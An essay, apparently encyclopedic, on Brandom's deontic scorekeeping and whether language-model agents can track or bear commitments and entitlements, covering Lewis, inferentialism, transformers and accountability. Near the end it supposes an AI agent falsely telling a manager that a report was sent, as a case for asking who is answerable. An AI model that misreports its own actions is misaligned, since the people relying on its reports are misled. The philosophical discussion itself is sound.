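# Deontic scorekeeping and AI: whether language models can track and bear commitments and entitlements

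## How deontic scorekeeping works

Deontic scorekeeping is an account of conversation that the American philosopher Robert Brandom set out in *Making It Explicit* (1994), most fully in its third chapter. "Deontic" means having to do with obligation and permission. On this account, people in a conversation keep a record, the deontic score, of what each participant's words commit them to and what each participant is entitled to say or do. A claim or promise changes the score, and understanding it means knowing what change it makes. Brandom developed the account to explain where the meaning of words comes from, and the debate about it has mostly been within the philosophy of language. The account now has practical relevance because companies use language models as agents that send reports, book rooms and describe their own actions to people.

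If an AI agent tells a manager "the report went out on Monday" and then "I will book the room", it is unclear who, if anyone, is answerable for those remarks. A human colleague who made them would be obliged to give evidence that the report went out, if anyone doubted it, and to book the room. One question is whether the agent has the same obligations and, if not, whether somebody else does. Another is whether the agent registers a colleague's obligations when the colleague makes the same remarks to it. These questions need separate answers because an agent might keep excellent track of other people's obligations and have none of its own.

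A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model (a system trained to continue text). In each call, the model produces some reasoning and an action, and the program carries out the action and includes the result in the next call. The context window is the limited stretch of text that the model can process in one call, so it must contain anything the agent is to use about the conversation so far. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents pick up unfamiliar rules, gave each agent the last ten steps of its own history and a lasting list of the violations it had observed. The designers of such an agent have therefore already decided much of what its record of who did what will contain.

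### Normative competence

Normative competence is the ability to recognise which norms apply, judge conduct by them and act accordingly. This definition closely follows *Artificial Persons* (2026), a philosophical paper on personhood in AI systems, which describes a capacity to form judgments and constrain actions in the light of a wide range of moral norms. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar writes of reasons where others write of norms, and divides the ability into two parts. Analytical competence is knowing which actions the reasons support, and practical competence is being disposed to take them. People can have either without the other, and Lazar concedes that his group has so far worked mostly on analytical competence.

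Some researchers use the term more narrowly, for the harder task of learning an unstated rule by watching what a community punishes. Li and colleagues built simulated cafés and shops in which six to ten agents, one of them a newcomer, run errands under a hidden rule. The fifty rules are deliberately arbitrary. Some put certain doors and zones off limits, and others require queuing in a zigzag. The newcomer can break the rule, but doing so marks it with a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the researchers froze the newcomer's stated belief about the rule and gave it new errands in which the shortest route always broke the rule. The best of seven language models finished its errands without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. The models learned something from their own penalties but very little from watching other agents obey or get caught.

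*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness. A newcomer joined a group of agents debating exam questions, and the group answered "No response." to anyone who broke a secret rule about wording, such as a rule to replace "because" with a made-up word. The newcomer could not learn the rule from a memory of earlier debates alone. It did better with an added component for inferring norms, but it also copied the other agents' meaningless quirks, and the better it followed the real rule, the more quirks it copied.

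*Artificial Persons* nevertheless holds that frontier models "already exhibit considerable normative competence", and Lazar thinks they probably reason about moral questions better than the median human. The two sets of findings are compatible, since applying a familiar norm is a different task from discovering a strange one. Familiar norms matter more for scorekeeping. The norm that people should be ready to back up their claims is among the best known, so failures with zigzag queues are weak evidence about whether a model can apply it. An agent in a real office does also have to learn some local norms, such as who has the final say on a deadline. Scorekeeping also requires keeping track of what each person has said and who still has to answer for it, which neither experiment measured.

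### Lewis's conversational score

The American philosopher David Lewis used the image of a score before Brandom's book, comparing conversation to baseball in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). In his broad sense, the score at any point in a game is a list of seven numbers: the runs of each team, the half and the number of the inning, and the strikes, balls and outs. Rules determine how the players' behaviour changes the score. The score also determines what counts as correct play, which is different after three strikes than after two.

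A conversation has a score in the same sense, though its components are not numbers. One component is the set of things that the parties take for granted. Another is the boundary between what somebody may and may not do. In Lewis's example, a master controls a slave by speech, and when the master calls a course of action impermissible, the boundary moves to make the remark true. Lewis called this kind of adjustment accommodation, and he thought it was the main difference between conversation and baseball. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has made a mistake, and the count stays at three balls. When a speaker says "all Fred's children are asleep" to people who have never heard of Fred's children, they usually let the remark pass. If nobody objects, everyone from then on takes it for granted that Fred has children.

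Lewis also asked where the score is. In baseball, one could point to the lights on the board, the umpire's head, or many heads "to the extent that they agree". For conversation, he defined the score as whatever the participants' "mental scoreboards" register. He defined a mental scoreboard by its role, as whatever mental representation changes during the conversation in roughly the way a score should under the rules. He declined to say more about what that representation might be.

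The components Lewis describes belong to the conversation as a whole. None of them records who must defend a claim if it is challenged, which is central to Brandom's account. The two accounts can be combined. A speaker who makes a claim can both propose adding information to the common ground (what all parties accept for the purposes of the conversation) and undertake a commitment. *Scorekeeping* (2018), a short paper on Lewis's suggestion, models the score so that a single assertion has both effects.

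### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

Brandom's record has two kinds of entry, commitments and entitlements. A commitment is what a claim or promise binds a speaker to, including consequences the speaker may not have noticed. An entitlement is the standing to make a claim or perform an act. In his essay *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, he says the significance of a speech act is how it changes the commitments and entitlements that one attributes and acknowledges.

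Commitment and entitlement vary independently. Linglib's *Scorekeeping Model of Assertion*, which formalizes Brandom's account as definitions in code, spells out the combinations. Someone who states a guess as fact is committed to the claim without being entitled to it, while a person with good evidence who keeps quiet has the entitlement but not the commitment.

Being committed or entitled is a normative status. Taking somebody to be committed or entitled is a normative attitude, and Brandom has separate verbs for the things people do here. To attribute a commitment is to treat someone as having it. To acknowledge a commitment is to attribute it to oneself. To undertake one is to do something, usually to make a claim, that makes it proper for others to attribute it. People regularly undertake more than they acknowledge, because their words have consequences they have not thought through.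 (Whether a status is anything over and above the attitudes people take is a dispute of its own.)

What follows from what depends on three relations between claims. Brandom illustrates each in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, a later and shorter statement of the theory.

A commitment-preserving inference takes a speaker from one commitment to another. Suppose a scorekeeper believes that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops. If a woman says that the yacht *John B.* is in the harbour, the scorekeeper will count her as committed to its being a sloop, "whether she knows it or not". The connection between being in the harbour and being a sloop comes from the scorekeeper's own belief about the harbour, not from logic alone.

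An entitlement-preserving inference gives a good but not conclusive reason for its conclusion. Someone who trusts the sailors' rhyme about a red sky at night will think that a person entitled to say the sky is red this evening is entitled, other things being equal, to say that tomorrow will be fine. That person is not yet committed to the claim that tomorrow will be fine, because the barometer may be falling, which is a good reason to expect a storm.

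Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. In Brandom's example, a speaker's claim that she will spend all of the next day at the office is incompatible with her claim that she will give a friend a lift to the airport that afternoon. A careless speaker can still make both claims, and she is then committed to both without being entitled to either.

Brandom thinks it a merit of his account that it can easily describe someone who holds conflicting beliefs. Theories that define a belief by the behaviour it causes have trouble with this, since one person cannot be in two states defined by incompatible behaviour at the same time. Conflicting obligations don't raise this problem, because people can make promises they cannot all keep. A conflict can also arise without anyone being at fault. In one of Brandom's examples, a microbiologist infers from a patient's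 symptoms that the bacteria on her slide are *E. coli*, and then sees the slide take on a stain that *E. coli* does not take. She now has two incompatible commitments. According to the theory, she has to revise something, but she needs microbiology to decide whether to doubt the symptoms, the exposure record or the stain.

Put together, the three relations yield a procedure. When a speaker makes a claim, each scorekeeper revises the record on that speaker as follows:

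1. Add to the speaker's commitments the claim itself and everything that, according to the scorekeeper, it commits the speaker to.
2. Add to the speaker's entitlements everything that, according to the scorekeeper, the claim is a good enough reason for.
3. Strike out every entitlement that is incompatible, according to the scorekeeper, with something the speaker is committed to.

The phrase "according to the scorekeeper" appears at each step and does a great deal of work, as the example below will show.

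Brandom also orders these relations by strength, based on what it is to defend a claim. A claim *p* incompatibility-entails a claim *q* when everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. For example, "she is a mammal" incompatibility-entails "she is a vertebrate", because whatever rules out being a vertebrate, such as being a squid, also rules out being a mammal. To challenge *q* properly, a speaker must assert something incompatible with *q* and be entitled to assert it. Since that assertion is also incompatible with *p*, every challenge to *q* is a challenge to *p*. A speaker who has taken on the defence of *p* has therefore taken on the defence of *q*, which is what being committed to *q* amounts to. By a similar argument, any inference that preserves commitment also preserves entitlement, at least until something defeats it. But an inference can preserve entitlement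 without preserving commitment, as the red sky example shows.

### Default and challenge

A claim changes the score in two ways. The audience gains a licence to repeat the claim and reason from it, and the speaker becomes responsible for justifying it if someone raises a suitable challenge. Scorekeepers grant the licence by default, because they treat a competent speaker as entitled to a claim until someone challenges it.

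A challenge calls an entitlement into question and obliges the speaker to respond. In Brandom's standard case, the challenger asserts an incompatible claim and is at least as entitled to it as the speaker is to the original. This requirement protects speakers, because a challenger whose other commitments conflict with the challenge lacks that entitlement, and someone who merely repeats "how do you know?" has not yet made a claim that needs an answer.

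The speaker can meet a challenge in three ways. One is to give a reason by making further claims that entail or at least support the disputed one. A speaker who got the claim from someone else can also defer to that person, leaving them to justify it. Or the speaker can withdraw the claim, which removes the commitment from the record, along with the consequences that depended on it.

If the speaker does none of these, Brandom thinks the consequence is "simply the loss of the authority" that the claim carried, so nobody may rely on the claim any longer. The commitment can remain, leaving the speaker bound by a claim he or she is no longer entitled to make. Linglib's stricter definitions treat a commitment that the speaker cannot back up as withdrawn. Brandom's version fits ordinary life better, because people who have lost an argument often keep their position and others still hold them to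 it.

### Ann, Ben and Cara

Three colleagues are discussing a report. Ben believes its deadline was Wednesday, and Cara believes it was the previous Friday. Neither has said so, and Ann, who is about to speak, has no view about the deadline. Each of them keeps a scorecard on every participant, including themselves, so there are nine cards. The table shows how the three cards about Ann change. Its last three rows are alternatives, each showing the cards after one of the answers Ann could give.

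| Move | Ann's card on herself | Ben's card on Ann | Cara's card on Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has spoken yet | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Ann says that the report was sent on Monday | Committed: sent Monday. Entitled by default | Committed: sent Monday; sent on time. Entitled to both by default | Committed: sent Monday; sent three days late. Entitled to both by default |
| Cara says that the server log shows nothing sent on Monday | Still committed. Entitlement in question; owes an answer | Still committed to both. Entitlement to both in question | Still committed to both. Entitlement to both in question |
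| *Answer 1, a reason:* Ann says that it went through the client's upload portal, which the log does not cover, and produces a receipt | Committed: sent Monday; sent through the portal. Entitled | The same, plus sent on time. Entitled to all three | The same, plus sent three days late. Entitled to all three, if Cara accepts the receipt |
| *Answer 2, deferral:* Ann says that her colleague Dev told her he had sent it on Monday | Committed: sent Monday. Entitled if Dev is | Committed: sent Monday; sent on time. Entitled only if Dev can deal with the log | Committed: sent Monday; sent three days late. Entitled only if Dev can deal with the log |
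| *Answer 3, withdrawal:* Ann says that she was mistaken | No commitment about when it went | Both commitments removed | Both commitments removed |

Ben and Cara both heard Ann's opening remark correctly, but they disagree about what it commits her to. Ben could fairly tell the client that by Ann's account the report was on time, and Cara could fairly tell their manager that by Ann's account it was late. Ann has mentioned no deadline and might be surprised by both of them. They disagree because each has carried out the first step of the procedure using his or her own beliefs.

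Ann's remark also changes the cards on Ben and Cara, because both are now entitled to repeat it. If Ben passes the news to the client and the client asks how he knows, he can point to Ann. But his entitlement to tell the client depends on Ann's, so Cara's challenge to Ann puts his in doubt too, perhaps without her realising it. By citing the log, Cara has also made a commitment of her own, and she must answer for it if she looked at the wrong server. Nobody keeps a card on the log, because it makes no commitments. It can be incomplete or faulty, but the person who relies on it is responsible.

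Ann's first answer shows that incompatibility, too, depends on who is keeping score. Cara's remark about the log may be true, but it counted against Ann only for people who assumed that everything leaving the office passes through that server. Once Ann mentions the portal, people can accept both remarks.

The three colleagues could share a single record containing only the entries on which all their cards agree. Linglib defines such an overlap, and its documentation calls the result a "lossy" version of the original. After Ann's first remark, the overlap is just "sent Monday". It leaves out everything that Ben and Cara are likely to quarrel about, so no one could tell from it that they are likely to quarrel.

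The other obvious remedy is to look up the deadline. If the contract says Wednesday, then surely Ann was committed to the report's being on time, whatever Cara believed. Brandom can accept a good part of this, since scorekeepers make mistakes and each of them distinguishes what really follows from Ann's words from what somebody merely thinks follows. But *Making It Explicit* argues that everyone draws this distinction from some point of view. The person who opens the contract has beliefs about which contract applies and what its terms mean, and so becomes another scorekeeper. That may be enough for practical purposes. A firm can appoint someone to keep an official record and agree to abide by it. Designers of dialogue systems do something similar with commitment stores, which are explicit lists of each participant's commitments that fixed rules update after each move. Such a list has authority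 because the participants give it authority, and Ben and Cara can still draw different conclusions from it.

### Promises and intentions

"I will book the room" is scored differently from "the report went out on Monday" because it expresses what Brandom calls a practical commitment. Someone who makes a factual claim takes it to be true, while someone who undertakes a practical commitment is bound to make a claim true, in this case that the room is booked. Competent agents reliably respond to acknowledging such a commitment by bringing about what it specifies. Brandom's simplest example is raising an arm. People can learn to do that when they resolve to, much as they can learn to report a red thing when they see one.

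Scorecards also record reliability. Suppose Ann withdraws her claim and says she will send the report by noon tomorrow. Ben and Cara both attribute to her a commitment to send it. Ben, who thinks Ann does what she says, takes this as a good reason to believe that the report will go out, and tells the client so. Cara, who has seen Ann miss deadlines, holds her to the commitment just as firmly but draws no conclusion about what will happen tomorrow. Attributing a commitment to someone is different from counting on them to keep it, and people who work with AI agents have reason to distinguish the two.

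Practical commitments have premises as well as consequences, and Brandom distinguishes several patterns of reasoning that lead to them. A man who wants to stay dry and sees that he needs an umbrella to do so concludes that he shall take one. This reasoning binds him because of what he wants. A civil servant who must treat the public with respect and sees that a certain reply would be disrespectful concludes that she shall not send it. This pattern binds anyone who holds the office, whatever they want. A third pattern, which Brandom illustrates with the wrongness of causing pain to no purpose, binds everyone regardless of wishes or office.

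A promise adds another party, because one person (the debtor) owes an action to someone else (the creditor). Ann can withdraw a factual claim on her own authority, just as she can change her mind if she merely intends to reorganise her files tomorrow. But if she has promised Ben the report by noon, she still owes it to him after saying she has changed her mind, and ordinarily only Ben can release her. A scorekeeper who tracks promises therefore has to record the creditor for each one.

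### Where views about AI diverge

Disagreement about AI agents and the deontic score is about three questions. The first is whether a language model can keep the score. To do this, a model would have to work out what Ann is committed to according to Ben and according to Cara without mixing them up, suspend an entitlement when it is challenged, and, when it removes a claim, remove the claim's consequences too. Researchers can test much of this by giving a model the conversation about the report and asking what Ben now takes Ann to have said about the deadline, or whether the client may still rely on Ben.

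Whether a model can itself be scored is harder to test. When an agent says that the report went out on Monday, others might hold the agent answerable for the claim, as they would Ann, or treat its words like the server log and hold only those who rely on them answerable. Brandom distinguishes a person who reports that something is red from a parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red things. Only the person's utterance commits the speaker to further claims and is open to demands for reasons. Brandom does not limit this status to humans. He writes that the practice he describes has the structure that communities of "extraterrestrials or of digital computers" would need to qualify as potential interlocutors. He leaves open whether any computer meets the condition, and philosophers who accept his account of the practice can still disagree about whether a chatbot takes part in it.

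The remaining question is whether a participant must have something to lose. If Ann fails to send the report, she risks losing her colleagues' trust and perhaps her job, and she may well care about both. Those who think obligation depends on such stakes will doubt that an agent with nothing at stake can be obliged to book a room for the manager. Others can reply that a civil servant's duties come with her office, whatever she wants, and ask why an agent could not hold an office in the same way.

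## The case that a language model can be a scorekeeper

If understanding a claim means knowing how it changes the score, then understanding is a practical skill. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, a lecture on whether a computer could talk, Brandom (2007) adds that the skill comes in degrees, so a speaker can grasp a claim without seeing all its consequences. If understanding requires only this skill, then anything that has the skill understands, whatever it is made of. A language model that followed the exchange between Ann, Ben and Cara and kept their cards correctly would then understand their claims.

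This argument relies on functionalism, which defines a mental state by its role in a larger system. Brandom compares beliefs to valves. Hydraulic, heart and electronic valves may share no physical property that other things lack, but they are all valves because of what they do. He finds this approach more promising for sapience, the capacity to use concepts and reason with them, than for sentience, which includes feeling pain and seeing red. Someone can therefore argue that a model can keep score without showing that it feels anything.

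Many philosophers think that sapience depends on sentience. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, cites Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience Without Sentience* (2026) among recent proposals that sapience is possible without sentience. Simonelli approaches language models through inferentialism, the view that a sentence's meaning lies in its role in inference, whose best-known defender is Brandom. Sambrotta himself thinks that models lack the capacity to have commitments and entitlements at all. That objection would remain even if sapience did not require sentience.

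### Brandom's version of the AI thesis

Brandom accepts the Turing test as a test of whether something can talk. If nobody could tell a system from a human speaker, however long and varied the conversation, he sees no point in denying that the system is really talking. But he rejects the usual explanation of how a computer could pass, which is that thinking consists in manipulating symbols by definite rules, as computers do, so a computer with the right program thinks. Brandom replies that a computer can simulate a forest fire without burning anything. Defenders of the usual view need to explain why simulating thought, unlike simulating anything else, must produce the real thing, and their only reason is a contentious theory of the mind.

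His own version of the thesis is about how complex abilities are built from simpler ones, and symbols have no special place in it. He starts from the notion of an autonomous discursive practice, which is a way of using language that people could have even if they had no other. Natural languages support such practices. Fortran does not, since no community could speak only Fortran. The AI thesis then says that there is some set of basic abilities that meets two conditions:

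1. An algorithm can combine the abilities into an autonomous discursive practice.
2. Something that does not engage in any such practice could have each of the abilities.

An algorithm here is a series of steps in which the result of one step can determine the next. Long division shows what Brandom has in mind. A pupil who can multiply and subtract needs only a procedure for combining the two in order to divide, and pupils can learn both before they can divide. Wiggling a finger is probably different, because people don't do it by doing something else. The second condition keeps the thesis from being trivial, since without it one could count talking itself among the basic abilities.

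### The argument from updating

Brandom doubts the thesis, though he does not claim "a knock-down argument" against it. He looks for something that every speaker must be able to do and that no algorithm could assemble from the abilities of non-speakers. His best candidate is updating, which means adjusting one's other beliefs when one belief changes. He equates updating with keeping score.

Every speaker must be able to update, since a person with no idea how a claim affects other claims attaches no meaning to it. Updating is hard because the effect of a new claim depends on everything else the person accepts, as it did with Cara's remark about the server log. For each commitment, a competent scorekeeper must know which further claims would defeat it and which would leave it intact. Brandom calls the second group the commitment's range of counterfactual robustness.

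Language makes the range of properties a speaker could consider enormous. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When the fridge turns on, every floor in the world comes to be made of fridgeons. People crossing a room rightly ignore this, and they would never finish if they had to check each of their beliefs against every such change. AI researchers know this difficulty as the frame problem. No one can draw up a permanent list of properties to ignore, because each property matters to some inference. For example, an electrician who wants to know whether Fodor's kitchen has power could learn it from the fridgeons. Speakers therefore have to judge what is relevant each time they make an inference.

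A creature without language cannot think about fridgeons, and Brandom points out that nobody can ignore what they cannot attend to. Only speakers can, or need to, sort relevant properties of this kind from irrelevant ones. The sorting ability therefore cannot be one of the basic abilities in the AI thesis, since those must be available to things that don't talk.

The argument is good up to that point, but it does not rule out building the sorting ability from other abilities that non-speakers have. Long division is not a basic ability either, yet it can be built from simpler ones. To close the gap, Brandom says there is no reason to expect such a construction to succeed. In a footnote, he calls this step "somewhat delicate" and adds that we have "no idea at all" how the construction would go. That was a fair report in 2007, but it is a weak premise because it would fail as soon as somebody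 found a method.

### Systems that learn

Brandom noticed that his argument might also rule out human infants learning to talk, which nearly all of them do. His answer is that training can lead from one ability to another without any algorithm that builds the second out of the first. Someone who can draw realistic horses may be able to learn to draw people, forge signatures and arrange flowers. Teachers can't say in advance what else the learner must be able to do for the training to work, and success may depend on accidents of biology and upbringing. One can in principle work out by reasoning alone whether an algorithm combines certain abilities into another, but one has to try a course of training to find out whether it works on a particular kind of learner.

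Brandom gave this lecture ten years before the invention of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and he does not discuss machine learning in it. But his description of training fits how developers train these models rather well. He takes the basic unit of training to be a stimulus, a response from the learner, a reaction from the trainer, and a change in how the learner will respond later. A language model receives text and predicts how it continues. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Later, people or other models rate its answers, and the weights change again, all without anyone writing a rule for ignoring fridgeons.

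The argument from updating applies to models that learn from text as well as to systems that people program rule by rule, because a trained model is still a program. Running it means multiplying and adding numbers on a fixed schedule. A pocket calculator, which cannot talk, could in principle do the same with enough time and memory. So if a language model engages in an autonomous discursive practice, both of Brandom's conditions hold and his pessimism was mistaken.

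Learning undermines the argument's last step. Brandom relied on our having no idea how to build the sorting ability from simpler ones, but training can find an algorithm that its developers had no idea how to write. The AI thesis, as Brandom states it, requires only that the algorithm exist, even if nobody can understand how it works. A defender of Brandom might rightly object that billions of weights do not analyse talking into simpler abilities in any way a person could follow, and this matters to philosophers who hoped the thesis would explain what talking is. Whether a particular model updates well enough to count as a scorekeeper is then an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by changing one claim in a conversation and seeing what else the model changes.

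Some readers take "autonomous" to demand more. *The Forms of Artificially Intelligent Life* (2025), a chapter that compares Brandom with Noam Chomsky and Ludwig Wittgenstein, describes autonomous practices as governed by norms within the practice and not by outside factors such as training data. On that reading, a model's training on human text counts against it. But Brandom's own definition concerns whether a practice could stand alone, which allows for learning it from others, as every child does. The chapter's more interesting demand is that participants be able to correct the norms themselves. A scorekeeper that could only apply the inferences it was taught, and never question them, could contribute little to an argument about whether the red-sky rhyme is reliable.

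### Inferentialism and the transformer

Even if nothing in principle stops a model from keeping score, whether current models work in a way that suits Brandom's theory is a separate question. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that they largely do. They examine the three devices Brandom uses to explain meaning: inference, substitution and anaphora.

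The case is strongest for inference. Brandom holds that people ordinarily reason by material inference, which is good because of what its words mean or what people accept about the world, not because of its logical form. "This is an apple, so it is a fruit" is good without the added premise that all apples are fruits. Older AI systems had logical operators built in and struggled with everyday inferences like this one. Language models learn such inferences directly from text, along with whatever formal logic they have.

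Arai and Tsugawa also use this point to answer an old criticism of inferentialism by Fodor and Ernest Lepore. The critics said that if meaning is a matter of inference, then somebody who infers from a cow's being brown that it is dangerous has made danger part of what "brown cow" means, when it is only a supposed fact about cows. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a model learns "bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, from patterns of use, with no label marking which is true by definition. Scorekeepers are in a similar position, since they could use the belief that all the yachts in the harbour were sloops without classifying it as fact or meaning.

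The match is weaker for substitution. Brandom distinguishes names from predicates by what happens when one expression replaces another. The inference from "the Morning Star is a planet" to "the Evening Star is a planet" works in both directions because both names refer to Venus, but the inference from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is a mammal" works in only one. Arai and Tsugawa admit that models don't sort words by any such test. They suggest, as a topic for research, a link between substitution and the network components that copy or suppress earlier words.

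Anaphora is the use of a word to pick up something earlier, as "it" does in "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy." A scorekeeper has to follow anaphora, because someone who answers Ann with "that can't be right" has challenged whatever "that" picks up. In transformers, a mechanism called attention determines how much each word draws on each of the others. Arai and Tsugawa looked at one part of BERT, an early transformer, as it processed the sentence about the pig, and found that "it" was strongly linked to "that" and "pig". Their example, which covers only one sentence, illustrates how a network could connect a pronoun with its source, but a scorekeeper also has to remember who made the claim and whether anyone has challenged it since.

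Arai and Tsugawa list several tensions in their own account. Brandom's theory is about whole claims, while a transformer computes with long lists of numbers that don't divide neatly into claims. This may matter less for scorekeeping than it seems to, because Lewis defined a mental scoreboard as whatever changes in the way a score should, and lists of numbers can do that. Other philosophers object that Brandom makes assertion too central to language, and Arai and Tsugawa find it unclear whether models treat assertions differently from other speech acts, as his theory presupposes. They also leave open whether models are sapient.

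Another difficulty concerns contact with the world. In Brandom's "strong" inferentialism, meaning includes the step from seeing something red to saying so and the step from "I will book the room" to booking it, whereas "hyper-inferentialism" includes only relations between sentences. Arai and Tsugawa concede that a model trained purely on text fits only the second theory, which most philosophers consider hopeless. But in a talk that PhilEvents lists as *How to be a hyper-inferentialist* (2025), the speaker argued that it is the only viable one, because a theory of meaning that brings in perceptual states is circular. People who want to treat AI agents as scorekeepers may not need to take sides. An agent that can read a photograph of a receipt and make a booking already has some connection to the world through both its inputs and its actions, though whether those inputs amount to perception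 is open to dispute.

### Truth by agreement

A scorekeeper also needs some notion of a claim's being correct, as opposed to merely usual. Arai and Tsugawa look for one in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which people compare a model's answers. The developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They do this by minimising the average of

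−ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ is the answer that people preferred, *y*₂ is the other answer, *r* is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for conversational models, in which a claim is true because language users agree on it, not because it corresponds to the facts. They think no other standard of truth is available to a text-only model, because its only contact with the world is through the people who write its training text, rate its answers and talk to it. They say that if someone changed every "apples are red" in the training text to "apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably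 come to believe the new claim.

The apple example counts against their theory at least as much as it supports it. If agreement in the feedback made claims true, a group of raters could make apples rainbow-coloured by preferring answers that said so. Brandom's theory avoids this result because it distinguishes what follows from a claim from what anyone thinks follows from it. A second problem is that the formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so it rewards the better of two false answers just as it rewards a true answer over a false one. It also does not identify which claim in a long answer was at fault, whereas a colleague who challenges Ann shows her which claim she has to defend.

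Arai and Tsugawa anticipate the complaint that training a model with human raters is mere conditioning, and respond with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between two ways of viewing a rule. An outside observer sees only that drivers tend to stop at red lights, whereas a driver who accepts the rule treats the light as a reason to stop. Norms and dispositions could then be the same thing seen from two points of view, for people and models alike. This answers the objection that a physical system could not follow norms. But the distinction requires somebody to hold the inside view, and while the human raters clearly do, critics dispute whether the model does.

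### In the game without playing

Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, makes a more modest claim for models. According to *LLMs are “in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it”*, Belshaw's summary of one of Wolfendale's posts, he accepts that current systems have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, but denies that this makes their output meaningless. Most people have never observed a black hole but can still talk about black holes, because they rely on a community that includes experts. Models may inherit content from human language in much the same way. He compares their output to rumours, which people can interpret, question and trace to their origins even though a rumour may have no identifiable author who meant it.

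Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the opposite view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, that models cannot plausibly have those intentions, and that the roles of concepts in a model's processing do not make up for their absence. Inferentialists reject the first premise, so more evidence about what models can do is unlikely to end the disagreement. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton makes a similar point about the wider dispute over whether models take part in language, which he thinks depends more on rival interpretations than on facts about how the systems function.

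The comparison with rumours suits Wolfendale's purpose, but a scorekeeper needs abilities that a rumour lacks. Nobody can demand reasons from a rumour, and the people who repeat it have to answer for it. Wolfendale draws a similar contrast between people and current models, since people can be asked for their reasons and the exchange can change their views. Models can do some of this, because a model can defend an answer or give it up within one conversation. But unless its developers provide some form of memory, it will start the next conversation with its original view.

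### Undertaking a commitment

Suppose a model does all this well. It says the report went out on Monday, produces the receipt when Cara mentions the log, and withdraws the claim when the receipt turns out to be for another file. Sambrotta grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted. He still regards their output as a simulation of assertion, because asserting something means undertaking a commitment, and in his view a system that merely conforms to patterns of inference does not undertake one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides the work similarly, with models supplying candidate moves and people deciding what standing those moves have. Sambrotta's objection is harder to dismiss than the one about intentions, since it comes from within inferentialism. But its supporters cannot simply compare the model to Brandom's parrot, which has no grasp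 of what follows from "That's red!"

Defenders of the model's abilities can reply that, for Brandom, undertaking a commitment means doing something that makes it proper for others to attribute one, not performing a hidden mental act. If the model's conduct matches a competent speaker's wherever it bears on whether such an attribution is proper, the critic must either name an ability that the model lacks or appeal to something that makes no difference to the conversation. Defenders can also allow for degrees. Sambrotta discusses a proposal by Williams and Bayne that places models midway, like children who are learning to speak. We begin to hold children to some of what they say before they can defend all of it. Sambrotta rejects the comparison because he thinks that models respond only to statistical norms about which words occur together, and so lack even a partial grasp of the norms of inference.

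The reply succeeds against anyone who demands a special inner ingredient, but it does not show that the model has undertaken a commitment. An actor who says on stage that the report went out on Monday has every ability that Ann has, but nobody may hold him to the remark, because he said it as part of a play. So whether it is proper to attribute commitments to the model depends on the practice in which people use it as well as on its abilities.

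In Brandom's theory, everyone who tracks other people's commitments also undertakes commitments, so the theory doesn't allow for a model that only does the tracking. To keep its own score of Ann's commitments, a model would need premises of its own, as Ben needed his belief about the deadline. It might take the deadline from a contract in its context window, use it to work out what Ann's remark implies, and drop it on learning that a later contract had replaced the first. Someone who defines belief by its role will say that the model had a commitment about the deadline, while Sambrotta will say that it behaved as if it had one.

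They don't have to settle this for every use of a model. If a manager asks what Ann has committed herself to according to Ben and according to Cara, the model can reason from Ben's beliefs for the first answer and Cara's for the second. It can answer both correctly without endorsing either deadline.

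## The case that people carry all the commitments

Suppose an AI agent tells a manager that a report went out on Monday when it did not, and the manager passes this on to the client. Some philosophers think the agent owes nobody anything, however well it follows conversations, because only people and their organisations can have commitments. They disagree about whom the agent's words commit. On the receiver version of this view, the words commit nobody until someone accepts and uses them, so the manager must answer to the client for relying on them. On the operator version, the company that runs the agent has told the manager something false, much as a company speaks through a press officer.

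### Asymmetric communication

Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, sets out the receiver version in *Asymmetric Communication*, a July 2026 paper. He begins with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that communication is complete only when a receiver interprets an utterance as an act of conveying something, whatever the sender privately meant. Engineers, by contrast, usually describe communication as the transfer of a message that a sender encodes and a receiver decodes. The sociologist Elena Esposito extended Luhmann's idea to algorithms. An algorithm's output can play the sender's part if people can interpret it and if it is neither fully predictable nor random, so a chatbot can take part in communication without understanding anything.

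Neither sociologist explains why one answer counts as correct and another as a mistake. Fenoglio takes that part of his account from Brandom, and argues that when people talk to models, all the scorekeeping happens on the human side. He calls this arrangement asymmetric communication and defines it by three conditions:

1. Only the receiver enforces standards of correctness.
2. Only people bear commitments and are accountable for them. When someone acts on an output, the consequences fall on the people who endorsed and deployed it.
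3. An output's practical standing depends entirely on what people do with it. If nobody reads it, it has none. If somebody reads and rejects it, it has the standing of a discarded move.

In the example, the manager decides whether the agent's statement is good enough to use, and makes a new claim by repeating it to the client. Because the second condition also covers the people who deployed the agent, Fenoglio still holds the company responsible. He and supporters of the operator version could agree about who should apologise and pay, but they would still disagree about whether anyone had made a claim before the manager accepted the agent's words.

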